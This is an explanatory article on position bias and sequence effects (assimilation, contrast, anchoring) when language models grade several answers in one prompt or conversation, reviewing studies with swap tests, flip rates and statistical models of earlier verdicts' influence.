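# Position bias when language models grade several answers at once

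## What happens when a language model grades several answers in one prompt?

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores, ranks, or gives a pass or fail to answers written by people or other models. Developers often give it several answers in one prompt to save money or to let it compare them. An answer's grade can then depend on its position in the prompt and on the surrounding text, including grades the judge has already written. The best-known effect of this kind is position bias, a change in the verdict caused by an answer's position rather than its content.

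A language model can grade the same answer differently when other answers share the prompt. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an example from a school science test that asked how an organism's range of tolerance relates to its optimum condition. The reference answer placed the optimum within the range. One student wrote, "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance," which is oddly worded but right, and the human grade was CORRECT. Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, also graded it CORRECT when it saw the answer alone, with a probability of 0.97. Xie and Alanwar then put the answer into three random batches, each with 24 other student answers. The model graded it PARTIAL as item 14 in one batch (with a probability that rounds to 1.00) and as item 15 in another (0.85), but CORRECT as item 8 in the third (1.00).

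A teacher could not tell from those probabilities that the grade depended on the batch. Within each batch, the grade did not change when Xie and Alanwar renamed the labels in front of the answers or reworded the instruction. The three batches differ in the answer's slot, the other 24 answers, and the order of those answers, so one example cannot show which of these differences changed the grade. The experiment it comes from, with 2,000 student answers, varies them separately.

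### What judges do, and how they receive answers

People use LLM judges mostly because the alternatives are slow or crude. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey *LLMs-as-Judges* that human annotation takes a lot of time and money, while older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count overlaps with a reference text, often miss fluency and coherence. A judge takes an answer and some criteria, sometimes with a reference answer, and returns a verdict. It can also explain the verdict or suggest improvements.

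An early use of judges was to score benchmarks such as MT-Bench, a test for chat assistants. A developer choosing between two models can also have a judge score both models' answers. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) also lists content moderation, loops that send a text back for revision until it passes, and preference learning, where a model in training learns from verdicts about which answers are better. Training can also use a reward model, which *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes as typically an LLM that outputs a single score instead of text.

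In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger model, Qwen 2.5-72B, on SciEntsBank, the collection of science answers that also supplied the example above. The model agreed with the human label on 76% of answers when it only had to choose between correct and incorrect, and on 57% when it had five categories. Its most common mistake was to confuse "correct" with "partially correct", the same two labels that the student's grade moved between when the batch changed.

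The judge can receive its material in several formats:

| Format | What goes into the prompt | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Single-item | The question and answer A. "Grade this answer from 0 to 2." | 2 |
| Pairwise | The question, answer A and answer B. "Which is better?" | B |
| Listwise | The question and answers A to D. "Rank them, best first." | C, A, D, B |
| Batch in one prompt | The scale, then 25 answers with labels c0 to c24. "Grade every answer from 0 to 2." | c0: 2, c1: 0, c2: 1, and so on |
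| Running conversation | The scale and one answer; after the judge's reply, the next answer, beneath everything so far | One grade per reply |

Single-item grading, also called pointwise grading, puts one answer into a fresh context. Pairwise judging calls for a choice between two answers, and listwise judging calls for a ranking. Li and colleagues warn that it is unreliable to infer a preference from two scores, or a ranking from a set of preferences. A judge that gives answer A a 5 and answer B a 4 may still choose B when it sees the two side by side, and a judge that prefers A to B and B to C may not prefer A to C.

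A batch grading prompt looks like a listwise judging prompt, but the model must give each answer its own grade on a fixed scale. The prompt that Xie and Alanwar used for science answers opens with the scale and includes the line "Each answer is graded on its own." It then lists the items, each with its question, reference answer and student answer, and ends with a request for one digit per item. Their batches mixed answers to assorted questions. When a batch instead contains rival answers to the same question, the judge has an obvious reason to compare them, so results from one kind of batch may not carry over to the other.

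In a running conversation, the judge grades the items one message at a time. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, describes this as a common way to save money in production systems for code review, moderation and exam marking. When a single prompt contains all 25 answers, the judge can see the last answer before it grades the first. In a conversation, the judge hasn't yet seen the later answers, so the only other answers that can influence a grade are the earlier ones, along with the judge's own replies to them.

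### Why people batch, and what they assume when they do

The most obvious reason to grade several answers in one prompt is cost. Grading 25 answers separately means sending the instructions and the scale 25 times instead of once. Pipal and colleagues, whom Xie and Alanwar cite, put the saving at more than 80% of token costs. Anthropic's guide to content moderation recommends this practice for work that doesn't need to happen in real time.

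The other reason to grade answers together is that the judge can compare them, and some evidence supports this. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) examined judges that rate one response at a time without a reference answer. These judges tended to be generous, since most responses look strong in isolation, and they produced many ties, which are little help to a developer who needs to know which of four decent answers is best. Their scores were also inconsistent. Across ten ratings of the same response, at least one in five differed from the judge's most frequent score.

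Anyone who batches answers to save money is relying on what Xie and Alanwar call separability, which means that an answer's grade depends only on that answer, and not on its slot or the other answers in the prompt. Single-item grading has this property because the prompt contains only one answer, although random sampling can still change the grade from run to run. Batch grading has it only if the model behaves that way. With the science answer it did not, even though the prompt told it to grade each answer on its own.

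A judge that compares answers, whether pairwise or listwise, should take all of them into account, so separability is the wrong standard for it. It should still give the same ranking when the answers are shuffled. Developers who batch answers to save money want no influence between them, while developers who batch them for comparison want some. If a grade changes with membership (which other answers share the prompt, whatever their order), that is an error for the first purpose but may be a benefit for the second. A change caused by reordering the same answers is an error for both purposes.

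### Telling the biases apart

Writers on LLM judges have borrowed a good many terms from psychology, and they do not always use them for the same thing.

To detect position bias, a tester has the judge grade the same answers again, changing only their order. A judge with no position bias would pick the same answer both times. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) ran this test on pairs of answers from LLMBar, a test set for judges. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges in the comparison, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. This percentage is called a flip rate, the share of decisions that differ between two gradings of the same items.

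"Lost in the middle" is also an effect of position, but it happens because the model misses material, not because it prefers a slot. Liu and colleagues, in work that Temkit summarises, found that models use material in the middle of a long prompt less well than material at its start or end. A judge might then grade a middle answer too high or too low, depending on what it missed. Position bias can occur even with just two short answers, neither of which is in the middle of a long prompt.

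The halo effect, in its original sense, occurs among one person's ratings on different traits, not across a batch of people. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920. Raters who thought well of someone in general marked that person high on everything, so ratings of separate traits were closely correlated. The closest equivalent for an LLM judge is scoring one essay on several dimensions. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score student essays and looked for correlation between sub-scores beyond what the writers' real abilities would explain. Sub-scores from a single call did reflect a common impression, and using a separate call for each dimension roughly halved the effect. It is still unclear whether the models show a stronger halo effect than trained people. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that they might, but a check with better-matched scoring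 schemes found no credible difference.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which cites Thorndike, has its LLM judges grade one criterion at a time because of concerns about the halo effect. However, a judge that grades this way can still have 25 answers in its prompt.

In discussions of batch grading, "halo effect" often means that a strong early answer raises the scores a judge gives to later ones. This is looser than Thorndike's use of the term, in which a good impression of one person spread across that person's traits. Research on sequences of ratings has a more exact term. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (Zhao, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) uses "assimilation" for later scores moving towards earlier ones, so that a good essay raises the next essay's score and a poor essay lowers it. It uses "contrast" for the opposite effect, in which an essay scores lower after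 a good one or higher after a poor one. The loose halo effect is therefore the half of assimilation in which the early answer was good.

Anchoring is a pull towards a number or verdict seen earlier. In the classic demonstration by Tversky and Kahneman, which Kapetanovic and colleagues recount, people watched a wheel of fortune stop and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Their estimates came to 25% after the wheel showed 10 and 45% after it showed 65, even though the wheel carried no information about the answer. For a language model acting as a judge, the anchor can be a score from an earlier round left in the prompt, or a grade the model itself wrote a few lines above.

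Some writers define anchoring more narrowly. Temkit uses the term only for cases where the prompt supplies a number, and treats a judge's habit of following its own run of yes or no answers as a separate effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues found a similar pull with category labels, which is a reason for the wider definition. Anchoring and assimilation overlap but are not the same. A pull towards an earlier grade is a kind of assimilation, but assimilation does not need a visible grade, because the text of a good neighbouring answer could be enough to cause it.

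### Human graders show sequence effects too

Human raters showed order effects before language models did. Zhao and colleagues studied 88 raters who marked 67,500 essays from a 2011 English examination in China on a 20-point scale. A computer assigned the essays at random. Other things equal, an essay was expected to score about 1.8 points higher if the previous nine scores were all high than if none were, though runs of nine high scores are very rare. In a more ordinary case, the expected score was about 0.6 points higher, or 13% of a standard deviation, when four of the previous nine scores were high than when only one was. This pattern, in which a score moves toward the ones before it, is called assimilation. Much of the earlier laboratory work found the opposite, with inexperienced raters giving a mediocre essay a higher mark after poor essays than after good ones.

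Scores don't drift in a consistent direction over a whole sequence either. Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, found that graders at a large American university gave lower scores and less polite comments to work they reached later. Canvas, the university's learning platform, lists students by surname, so the lower scores went to students late in the alphabet. FOX 7 Austin's *Study finds lower grades given to students* reported a gap of 0.6 points out of 100 between these students and those with surnames from A to E. In figure skating, later performers have the advantage. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, cite a finding that a skater who performs one place later ranks about 2% higher on average.

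People also differ greatly in how much the sequence affects them. Seven of the 88 raters in the Chinese examination showed no detectable effect, and more experienced raters showed a smaller one. Zhao and colleagues attribute the assimilation partly to tiredness after days of intensive marking. A model does not tire in that sense, so if an LLM judge shows the same pattern, it must have a different cause.

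## How much does the order of the answers alone change the verdict?

The usual check for position bias between two answers is the swap test, in which the judge compares the same answers again in a fresh context with their order reversed. If the judge picks the first slot both times, it has chosen different winners, so at least one of its verdicts is wrong. The tester can tell this without knowing which answer is better.

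### Scoring the test

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses three measures. The first is repetition stability, which the tester checks before swapping any answers. The tester repeats an identical prompt and records the share of replies that match the judge's most common verdict, so replies of A, A and B score two thirds. A judge whose verdicts vary on identical prompts will also vary after a swap, and the tester could mistake this for position bias. With the three repeats that Shi and colleagues used, a judge choosing at random between two options would score 0.75 on average, so a score in the 0.80s is less impressive than it looks.

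Position consistency is the share of pairs in which the same answer wins in both orders. Preference fairness measures which slot gains when changing the order changes the winner. It runs from -1 (the first slot always wins) to +1 (the second slot always wins), and 0 means neither slot has an advantage.

Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders. In 70 of them the same answer wins twice, in 22 the first slot wins twice, and in 8 the second slot wins twice. Position consistency is 0.70. For preference fairness, the formula multiplies each count of reversals by its share of all 30 reversals and subtracts one product from the other:

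8 × (8/30) − 22 × (22/30) = 2.13 − 16.13 = −14

The lowest possible value for 100 pairs is −100 and the highest is +100, so rescaling gives a fairness of −0.14, a mild lean towards the first slot. The weighting in the formula cancels out, so fairness is the share of pairs that went to the second slot minus the share that went to the first, which here is (8 − 22)/100.

Neither fairness nor consistency is much use without the other. A judge whose 30 reversals split 15 and 15 would have a perfect fairness of 0 but still give contradictory verdicts on 30% of pairs. A judge that picked answers at random would also have a fairness of about 0, with a consistency of 0.50.

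### Close answers and clear winners

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of position bias in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They sampled two GPT-3.5 answers to each of the opening questions of MT-Bench, then had models judge each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured the answer shown first. Claude-v1 chose the first answer in both orders on 75.0% of pairs and never chose the second answer in both orders.

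This was a hard test, because even people could not always tell the two answers apart. GPT-4 did better when the answers came from different models. It was consistent on 67.5% of pairs when comparing GPT-3.5 with the closely matched Claude-v1, and on 98.8% when comparing GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-13B, a much weaker model with no training as a chat assistant. Consistency also varied by subject, at 36% on humanities questions, 42% on writing, and 86% on mathematics and coding.

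A judge can be highly consistent across answer orders and still be wrong. In a separate test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 judged answers to ten mathematics questions in both orders and accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of the 20 cases.

Shi and colleagues extended the test to 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, collecting more than 150,000 judgments on 22 tasks from MT-Bench and DevBench, a software development benchmark. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 and Claude-3.5-Sonnet both had a consistency of 0.82, while Claude-3-Haiku and Gemini-1.0-pro had 0.57. GPT-4's figure is well above the 0.65 from 2023, but the pairs were also easier to judge, because each answer was compared with one from Vicuna-13B, an early open model, and many pairs had a clear winner. Most judges had a repetition stability above 0.85, and the best exceeded 0.95, which suggests that most of their reversals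 were not random.

Of the influences Shi and colleagues describe, the gap in quality between the answers had the strongest effect on consistency. They measured quality by a model's win rate, counting a tie or a reversed verdict as half a win, and defined the gap as how far that rate was from 50%. Consistency was lowest near 50% and rose towards 0% and 100%. The lengths of the question, the answers and the whole prompt made little difference.

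Part of this relationship comes from how the gap was measured. Reversed verdicts count as half a win for each side, so they pull the win rate towards 50%. A judge that reversed itself on every pair would give both models exactly 50%, however different their answers were. Consistency can therefore never be less than twice the measured gap. The comparison between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B avoids this problem because the difference between those models did not have to be inferred from the judge's verdicts. It supports the same conclusion, but on far fewer pairs.

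### How much of the reversal is chance?

Reversal rates still vary widely among newer judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite inconsistent on 25.3% of 1,120 pairs of answers, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and the older Llama3-8B on 76.2%. These are all small or inexpensive models. The stronger MiniMax-M2.7 did better on LLMBar, but that is a different set of pairs, which may explain some of the gap.

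Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, controlled for length, one of the easiest ways to tell two answers apart. Four models summarised 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, and a program sent drafts back until nearly all were within 10% of the same target length. The longer summary won about 74% of comparisons before this step and about 57% after it. Four judges then compared every pair of summaries in both orders and had to choose a winner. Each judge saw all 1,200 pairs with the article above the summaries and again with it below them.

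| Judge | Place of the article | First slot won twice | Second slot won twice | All reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Above | 52% | 1% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Below | 7% | 26% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Above | 11% | 17% | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Below | 10% | 36% | 46% |
| GPT-5-mini | Above | 15% | 12% | 27% |
| GPT-5-mini | Below | 8% | 40% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Above | 19% | 6% | 25% |
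| GPT-OSS-120b | Below | 11% | 12% | 24% |

(Rounding means that some rows do not add up exactly.)

DeepSeek-V3.1's verdicts were far from random, even though its 53% is close to the 50% that coin tosses would produce. Nearly all of its reversals favored the first slot, whereas coin tosses would have split them evenly between the slots.

Zarei and colleagues measured how often a judge changes its verdict when the prompt stays the same. They sent each prompt three times for 50 of the articles, with the article below the summaries. If order had no effect, swapping the summaries would change the verdict about as often as repeating the same prompt. GPT-4o-mini changed 1.6% of its verdicts between identical calls but reversed 45% to 47% after a swap, so almost all of its inconsistency came from order. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed a similar pattern, with 4.1% changed between identical calls and 31% to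 33% reversed after a swap.

The two judges that reason before answering were less stable. GPT-5-mini changed 12.8% of its verdicts between identical calls and 42% to 46% after a swap. GPT-OSS-120b changed 14.9% between identical calls and 21% to 26% after a swap, so chance could account for more than half of its reversals in this layout, and a single swap test would have overstated its position bias. The almost even split between its two slots in the table is also consistent with chance.

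The pairs of summaries whose verdicts reversed were about as similar as the other pairs, averaging 0.876 against 0.868 on a standard measure of textual similarity where 1 means identical. All the summaries were near-paraphrases of one another. Zarei and colleagues suggest that a judge falls back on position when it has to choose but finds little difference in quality. That would fit the earlier results on close answers, but without human ratings the researchers could not check how different the summaries really were.

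Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, used many more repeats on far fewer questions. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared 29 pairs of good answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a question went against its own majority. Each judge was unanimous on at least eight questions, but its rate was above 20% on eight others. The flip rate between two gradings is a different measure. If 14% of verdicts on a question oppose the majority and there are no ties, two single trials will disagree about 24% of the time.

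The 13.6% also mixes the effects of order and chance, because Yagubyan shuffled the two answers from trial to trial. Either a strong slot preference or random answering could produce a high rate. When Yagubyan reran the comparison at temperature 0, which removes most random sampling, the rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, so sampling probably explains much of the original figure. At the normal setting, a single trial matched the majority of all 50 trials 86.6% of the time, and it took a vote of 11 trials to reach 95%.

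Yagubyan also reports a bias toward the first answer, based on GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict, which favored answer A on 21 of the 29 questions. But GPT-4o-mini wrote every answer A and the larger GPT-4o wrote every answer B. The judge may have preferred its own model's writing, so this result is weak evidence of position bias.

### First slot or last slot?

Later work does not support the impression, left by the 2023 results, that judges generally favour the answer they read first. On MT-Bench, 11 of the 15 judges that Shi and colleagues tested leaned towards the second slot, though some only barely. GPT-4o leaned towards the first, with a fairness of −0.12. A judge's preference could also change with the material. Claude-3.5-Sonnet was almost neutral on MT-Bench (0.01) but favoured the second slot on DevBench (0.22), while GPT-4 went from 0.02 to −0.13. The most extreme case was Claude-3-Haiku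 on DevBench, with a consistency of only 0.23 and a fairness of 0.75, which means that nearly all of its inconsistent verdicts favoured the second slot.

The layout of the prompt can determine which position the judge favours. In seven of the eight rows in the table above, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, which is the first when the article comes above the summaries and the second when it comes below. The exception was GPT-4o-mini with the article above. With the same summaries and instruction, DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured the first slot by 52 to 1 when the article came above and the second by 26 to 7 when it came below.

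It is unclear how far this rule extends. MT-Bench prompts put the question before the answers, so a preference for the answer nearest the question should favour the first slot. The 2023 judges did favour the first slot, but most of those in the later study did not. A question of a line or two may not influence a judge the way a whole article does.

An ordinary swap test can't separate a bias toward the first slot from a bias toward the label "A", because the answer in the first slot is always labelled "A". Zheng and colleagues found that much of Claude-v1's apparent preference for the first answer was a preference for the name "Assistant A". When they renamed the assistants in their prompt, the model's consistency rose from 23.8% to 56.2%, and most of its remaining bias moved to the second slot.

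Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, separated the effect of an answer's slot from that of its label by swapping the slots, the labels, both or neither. They tested three decision models, which return a choice with probabilities and write no text. Each model compared 1,500 pairs of jokes and other short humorous texts, 1,500 of helpful responses and 1,500 of summaries. When an identical request was repeated, the models reversed at most 3.2% of their choices.

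One of them, Jev, gave a summary 6.1 percentage points more probability in the second slot than in the first, and it also favoured the second slot on the other two tasks. Perplexity Decider favoured the first slot by 4.6 points on humour and the second by 4.4 points on helpfulness. Clef Flash showed no measurable slot preference on any task, but it favoured the label A by 8.6 points on humour and B by 8.2 points on summaries. An ordinary swap test would have counted this label preference as position bias. These figures are shifts in probability, many of them too small to change the winner, so they cannot be compared with the reversal rates of text-writing judges.

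### Three answers or more

A tester can build a ranking from pairs, but position bias makes some of those pairs unusable. Zarei and colleagues examined 800 sets of three summaries of the same article for each judge and layout. A set could give a dependable ranking only if all three of its pairs kept the same winner when the order of the two summaries was swapped. Between 117 and 365 sets met this condition, depending on the judge and layout. At most 1.7% of those sets contained a cycle, in which the first summary beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first.

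Shi and colleagues showed four judges three answers at once and asked them to pick the best, rotating the answers so that each appeared once in every slot. A judge counted as consistent only if the same answer won all three times. Consistency was lower than on pairs for every judge, falling from 0.82 to 0.67 for Claude-3.5-Sonnet, from 0.76 to 0.68 for GPT-4o, from 0.62 to 0.55 for Gemini-1.5-pro, and from 0.70 to 0.34 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

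Some of this decline comes from a stricter test. A judge choosing at random would pick the same answer in both orders of a pair half the time, but in all three orders of three answers only one time in nine. The three-answer sets also had no fixed opponent, whereas every MT-Bench pair included Vicuna-13B. Even so, GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weakest judge of the four, declined far more than the others and seems to have handled the extra answer worst.

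The direction of the bias is harder to determine from this experiment. Shi and colleagues counted a preference for the first slot as primacy and a preference for either of the other two as recency, with positive scores indicating recency. Because two of the three slots count as recency, inconsistent choices spread evenly over all three would also give a positive score. Three of the four judges had positive scores, from 0.17 to 0.33, but these don't necessarily show a lean towards later answers.

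Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied longer lists in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. GPT-4o ranked six or seven answers to the same prompt, either directly or after first stating which answer it preferred in every possible pair. The researchers scored both the final ranking and these intermediate preferences. To measure position bias, they calculated the correlation between how far apart two answers stood in the prompt and which of them GPT-4o preferred. A correlation of 0 would mean no consistent advantage for earlier or later positions.

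| What they scored | Accuracy, MT-Bench | Accuracy, RM-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Position bias, RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ranking | 86.8% | 69.9% | 0.056 | 0.105 |
| Ranking written after pairwise preferences | 83.7% | 62.4% | 0.041 | 0.100 |
| The pairwise preferences themselves | 80.8% | 62.1% | 0.033 | 0.079 |

With all three methods, GPT-4o tended to favour answers that came earlier in the prompt, though the correlations are small. Direct ranking was the most biased method but also the most accurate. The order of the three methods was the same on a third dataset, Nectar, although GPT-4o's own pairwise verdicts served as the correct answers there. Reducing position bias, for example by swapping the answers or allowing ties, is therefore not enough to make a judge better.

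Having the judge write out its reasoning does not reliably reduce the bias either. In the long lists, bias was lower when the judge produced intermediate preferences, which resemble reasoning. But when GPT-4o chose between two answers on RewardBench, another set of human-labelled pairs, writing an explanation before the verdict made the shifts caused by order more extreme and left their average size almost unchanged. On a scale from 0 to 1, swapping the answers moved its preference by an average of 0.086 with an explanation and 0.087 without one. The mean squared change, which gives more weight to large shifts, was 0.083 with an explanation and 0.037 without. With explanations, then, most pairs hardly moved and roughly one in twelve reversed almost completely, while without them the shifts were smaller and spread across more pairs.

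The correlation that Wang and colleagues used for lists detects an advantage that grows or shrinks steadily from the top of the list to the bottom. But it could be close to zero for a judge that favoured both the first and last answers over those in between.

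## Does a strong early answer raise or lower the grades that follow?

Moving an answer to another slot also changes which answers come before it. When a mediocre answer follows an excellent one, assimilation (loosely called the "halo effect", or anchoring on the first grade) would raise the mediocre answer's grade, and contrast would lower it.

Tests of the halo effect in its original sense can't show which of these predictions is right. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes one such test, in which a model reads something good or bad about one attribute of an asset and then rates another. A model could show a strong halo effect on this test and still grade two different answers independently. A better test keeps the later answers fixed and changes only the earlier ones.

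### The same passages after good and poor ones

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, ran this test with search passages. They took ten queries, such as "how long is life cycle of flea", from a public collection for testing search engines. People had already rated each passage in it from 0 (nothing to do with the query) to 3 (contains the exact answer). Every batch opened with passages that were either all rated 3 or all rated 0, and ended with passages rated 2. The judge then scored the whole batch on the same scale. The researchers ran 20 trials per query, with four early and four later passages, four and eight, or eight and eight.

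The later passages were identical in both versions, so a judge that kept the items apart would have given them the same scores. These are the average scores of the later passages over the ten queries:

| Judge | 4 + 4 passages, after highly relevant ones | 4 + 4, after irrelevant ones | 8 + 8 passages, after highly relevant ones | 8 + 8, after irrelevant ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.37 | 1.86 | 1.30 | 1.86 |
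| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 2.06 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.68 | 2.07 | 1.97 | 2.10 |
| Llama-2-70B | 1.65 | 2.04 | 1.75 | 1.70 |

Seven of the eight comparisons showed contrast, meaning that the later passages scored lower after good passages than after poor ones. For GPT-4o, the gap was 0.59 points in the short batches and 0.77 in the long ones, on a scale spanning only three points. On the flea query, GPT-3.5 gave the later passages in long batches an average of 0.61 after good passages and 1.84 after poor ones.

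Llama-2-70B was the exception. It showed contrast in the shortest batches, no significant difference with four early and eight later passages, and a slight reversal with eight of each. The reversal averaged 0.05 points and was only just statistically significant, but the effects on individual queries were larger and went both ways. Later passages scored significantly higher after good ones on five queries and significantly lower on two. GPT-4o also showed assimilation on one query, about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, though not in the longest batches. Chen, Liu and colleagues note that studies of people rating search results have found both effects too.

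All the passages in a batch address the same query, so these batches resemble rival answers to one question more than most do. But the experiment never put average passages first, so it cannot show whether the good passages lowered the later scores or the poor ones raised them. It also doesn't show that the good passages had to come first. The judge had the whole batch in its prompt before it wrote any score, so good passages at the end might have lowered the other scores just as much. The four models are also old by now.

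### Thirty proposals in 200 orders

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, put 30 research proposals in one prompt and had three newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, accept or reject them in turn. The researchers shuffled the proposals into 200 orders and gave every judge the same 200, which produced 6,000 verdicts per judge.

Gemini accepted 73.0% of the proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance. Part of this gap could arise because each proposal appears only once per batch, so after the judge accepts a good one, the remaining proposals are slightly worse on average. In a batch of 30, this effect can produce a gap of at most 1/29, or 3.4 percentage points, about half of the 6.4 points Li and Ding observed.

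Their statistical model removes this problem by giving each proposal its own quality term. It works on log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection:

log-odds of acceptance = quality + β₁ × last verdict + β₂ × second-last verdict + β₃ × third-last verdict + first-slot term + batch term

An earlier verdict counts as 1 if the judge accepted and 0 if it rejected, so a negative β means that the judge is less likely to accept a proposal after accepting an earlier one. The first-slot term applies only to the first proposal in each batch. The batch term allows for the judge being more lenient in some batches than in others.

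The coefficient for the previous verdict was negative for all three judges. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it was −1.055. If this judge would accept a proposal with a probability of 70% after a run of rejections, the log-odds are ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If it has just accepted the previous proposal, the log-odds fall to 0.85 − 1.055 = −0.21, a probability of about 45%. Claude's coefficients for the two verdicts before that were −0.380 and −0.311, so after three acceptances in a row the probability would be about 29%. Gemini's coefficient for the previous verdict was −0.529, which would lower the probability from 70% to 58%. Earlier verdicts had no detectable influence on Gemini's decisions.

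Being graded first raised an item's chance of acceptance when Claude was the judge and slightly lowered it when Gemini was. Li and Ding used their estimates for each judge to simulate batches of six items, nearly all of equal quality. With Claude's estimates, an average item had a 91% chance of acceptance in the first slot, 42% in the second, and between 51% and 54% after that. With Gemini's estimates, the chance was 66% in the first slot and 69% or 70% in the others.

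Within each batch, an acceptance made the next acceptance less likely. The batch term can still produce something that looks like a halo effect, because high grades cluster in the more lenient batches. Someone comparing whole batches might conclude that good early grades had raised the later ones. The term was largest for GPT-5.4-mini, where a batch one standard deviation more lenient than average would raise a 50% chance of acceptance to about 75%. Every batch contained the same 30 proposals, so this leniency did not come from better material.

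Li and Ding built the model to compare groups of items as well as to rank them. To check it, they collected 100 new batches of the same proposals and counted how often an acceptance or rejection followed each kind of earlier verdict. Of 36 such frequencies, 34 fell within the ranges the model predicted. They warn that other judges and tasks may need a different version of the model.

The model accounts for the verdict on the previous proposal but not for the proposal's quality. Accepted proposals are usually strong, so the next proposal's chances could fall because the judge has read a strong proposal or because it has just written "accept".

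### A history of yes or no

Temkit had twelve models answer yes or no to one of three questions in a running conversation: whether code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate, or whether a meal was a healthy choice. Each model judged each test item alone and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier turns. The verdicts in those turns were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. The full experiment took 84,088 calls. Temkit wrote the earlier turns in advance, with correct verdicts, so a history of mostly "no" verdicts was also a history of mostly bad code, inappropriate comments or unhealthy meals.

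The published scores do not support Temkit's conclusion that judges conform to the history and that negative histories have the stronger effect. Each score is the share of replies that gave a particular verdict after the history, minus the share that gave it when the judge saw the item alone. That verdict is "yes" for a mostly-"yes" history and "no" for the other two histories. A negative score after a mostly-"no" history therefore means that "no" became less common.

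| Earlier verdicts | Average score | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | −0.113 | "Yes" became about 11 points more likely |
| Half "yes", half "no" | −0.101 | "Yes" became about 10 points more likely |
| 90% "yes" | +0.053 | "Yes" became about 5 points more likely |

Other results in the same paper support this reading. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected the comment "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" all ten times when it saw the comment alone. After ten turns of mostly "no" answers, it called the comment appropriate all ten times. In the code reviews, the probability that the first word of the reply would be "yes" started at 0.13 or 0.14 for both models in that test and rose after every kind of history.

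Temkit's headline figure, a shift of about five points towards "no", is the average of the three scores in the table, with a rise in "yes" subtracted from two falls in "no". The average change in how often the judge approves is about nine points towards "yes".

Any history of judgments made the judges more lenient, but a history of approvals did so less than a balanced one. This difference is a contrast effect, and it was stronger on borderline items. On items that Temkit had classed as ambiguous, the estimated rise in "yes" answers, from a statistical model of the results, was 21 points after mostly "no", 16 after a balanced history, and only 4 after mostly "yes".

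The average score also varied with the judge's own uncertainty. It was −0.135 on the items the judge was least certain about when it saw them alone, and −0.041 on items where its verdicts had all agreed. Across all items, the most common verdict changed in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history.

The leniency came mainly from earlier judgments, not from the length of the conversation. Temkit replaced 50 balanced judgments with 50 trivia questions and their answers, and tested two models on the code reviews. GPT-4.1 Nano became 5 percentage points more likely to answer "yes" after the trivia and 30 points more likely after the judgments. For Llama 3.2 3B, the increases were 18 and 45 points.

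Fifty earlier turns shifted the verdicts no more than five did. If each earlier verdict added a small influence, the shift should have grown with the number of turns. Temkit also reports that the position of negative turns in the conversation is irrelevant, because five of them had the same effect at the start, at the end or spread among 45 balanced turns. This is weak evidence, because the five negative turns may have added nothing in any position. The likelihood of "yes" rose by 36 to 39 points in all three arrangements, but 50 balanced turns alone had raised it by 30 points for one of the two models and 45 for the other.

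### Verdicts and texts can have opposite effects

In all three experiments, the earlier texts and the earlier verdicts changed together. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated them in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*. They gave a model a written policy, three past cases and one customer request to decide, such as a request for a refund or a warranty repair. The model made only one decision, so this is not batch grading. The 65 requests were close calls, and each past case was a near-copy of the request with a few facts changed.

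One guest requested a refund because their holiday rental ran out of hot water after ten minutes of showering. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in three of six attempts when it saw no past cases. When the record showed that the company had denied three weaker claims, such as one about a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side, DeepSeek approved the refund in none of six attempts. When the record showed that the company had approved the same three claims, it approved the refund in all six. In this case, DeepSeek's decisions moved toward the earlier verdicts, an effect called assimilation.

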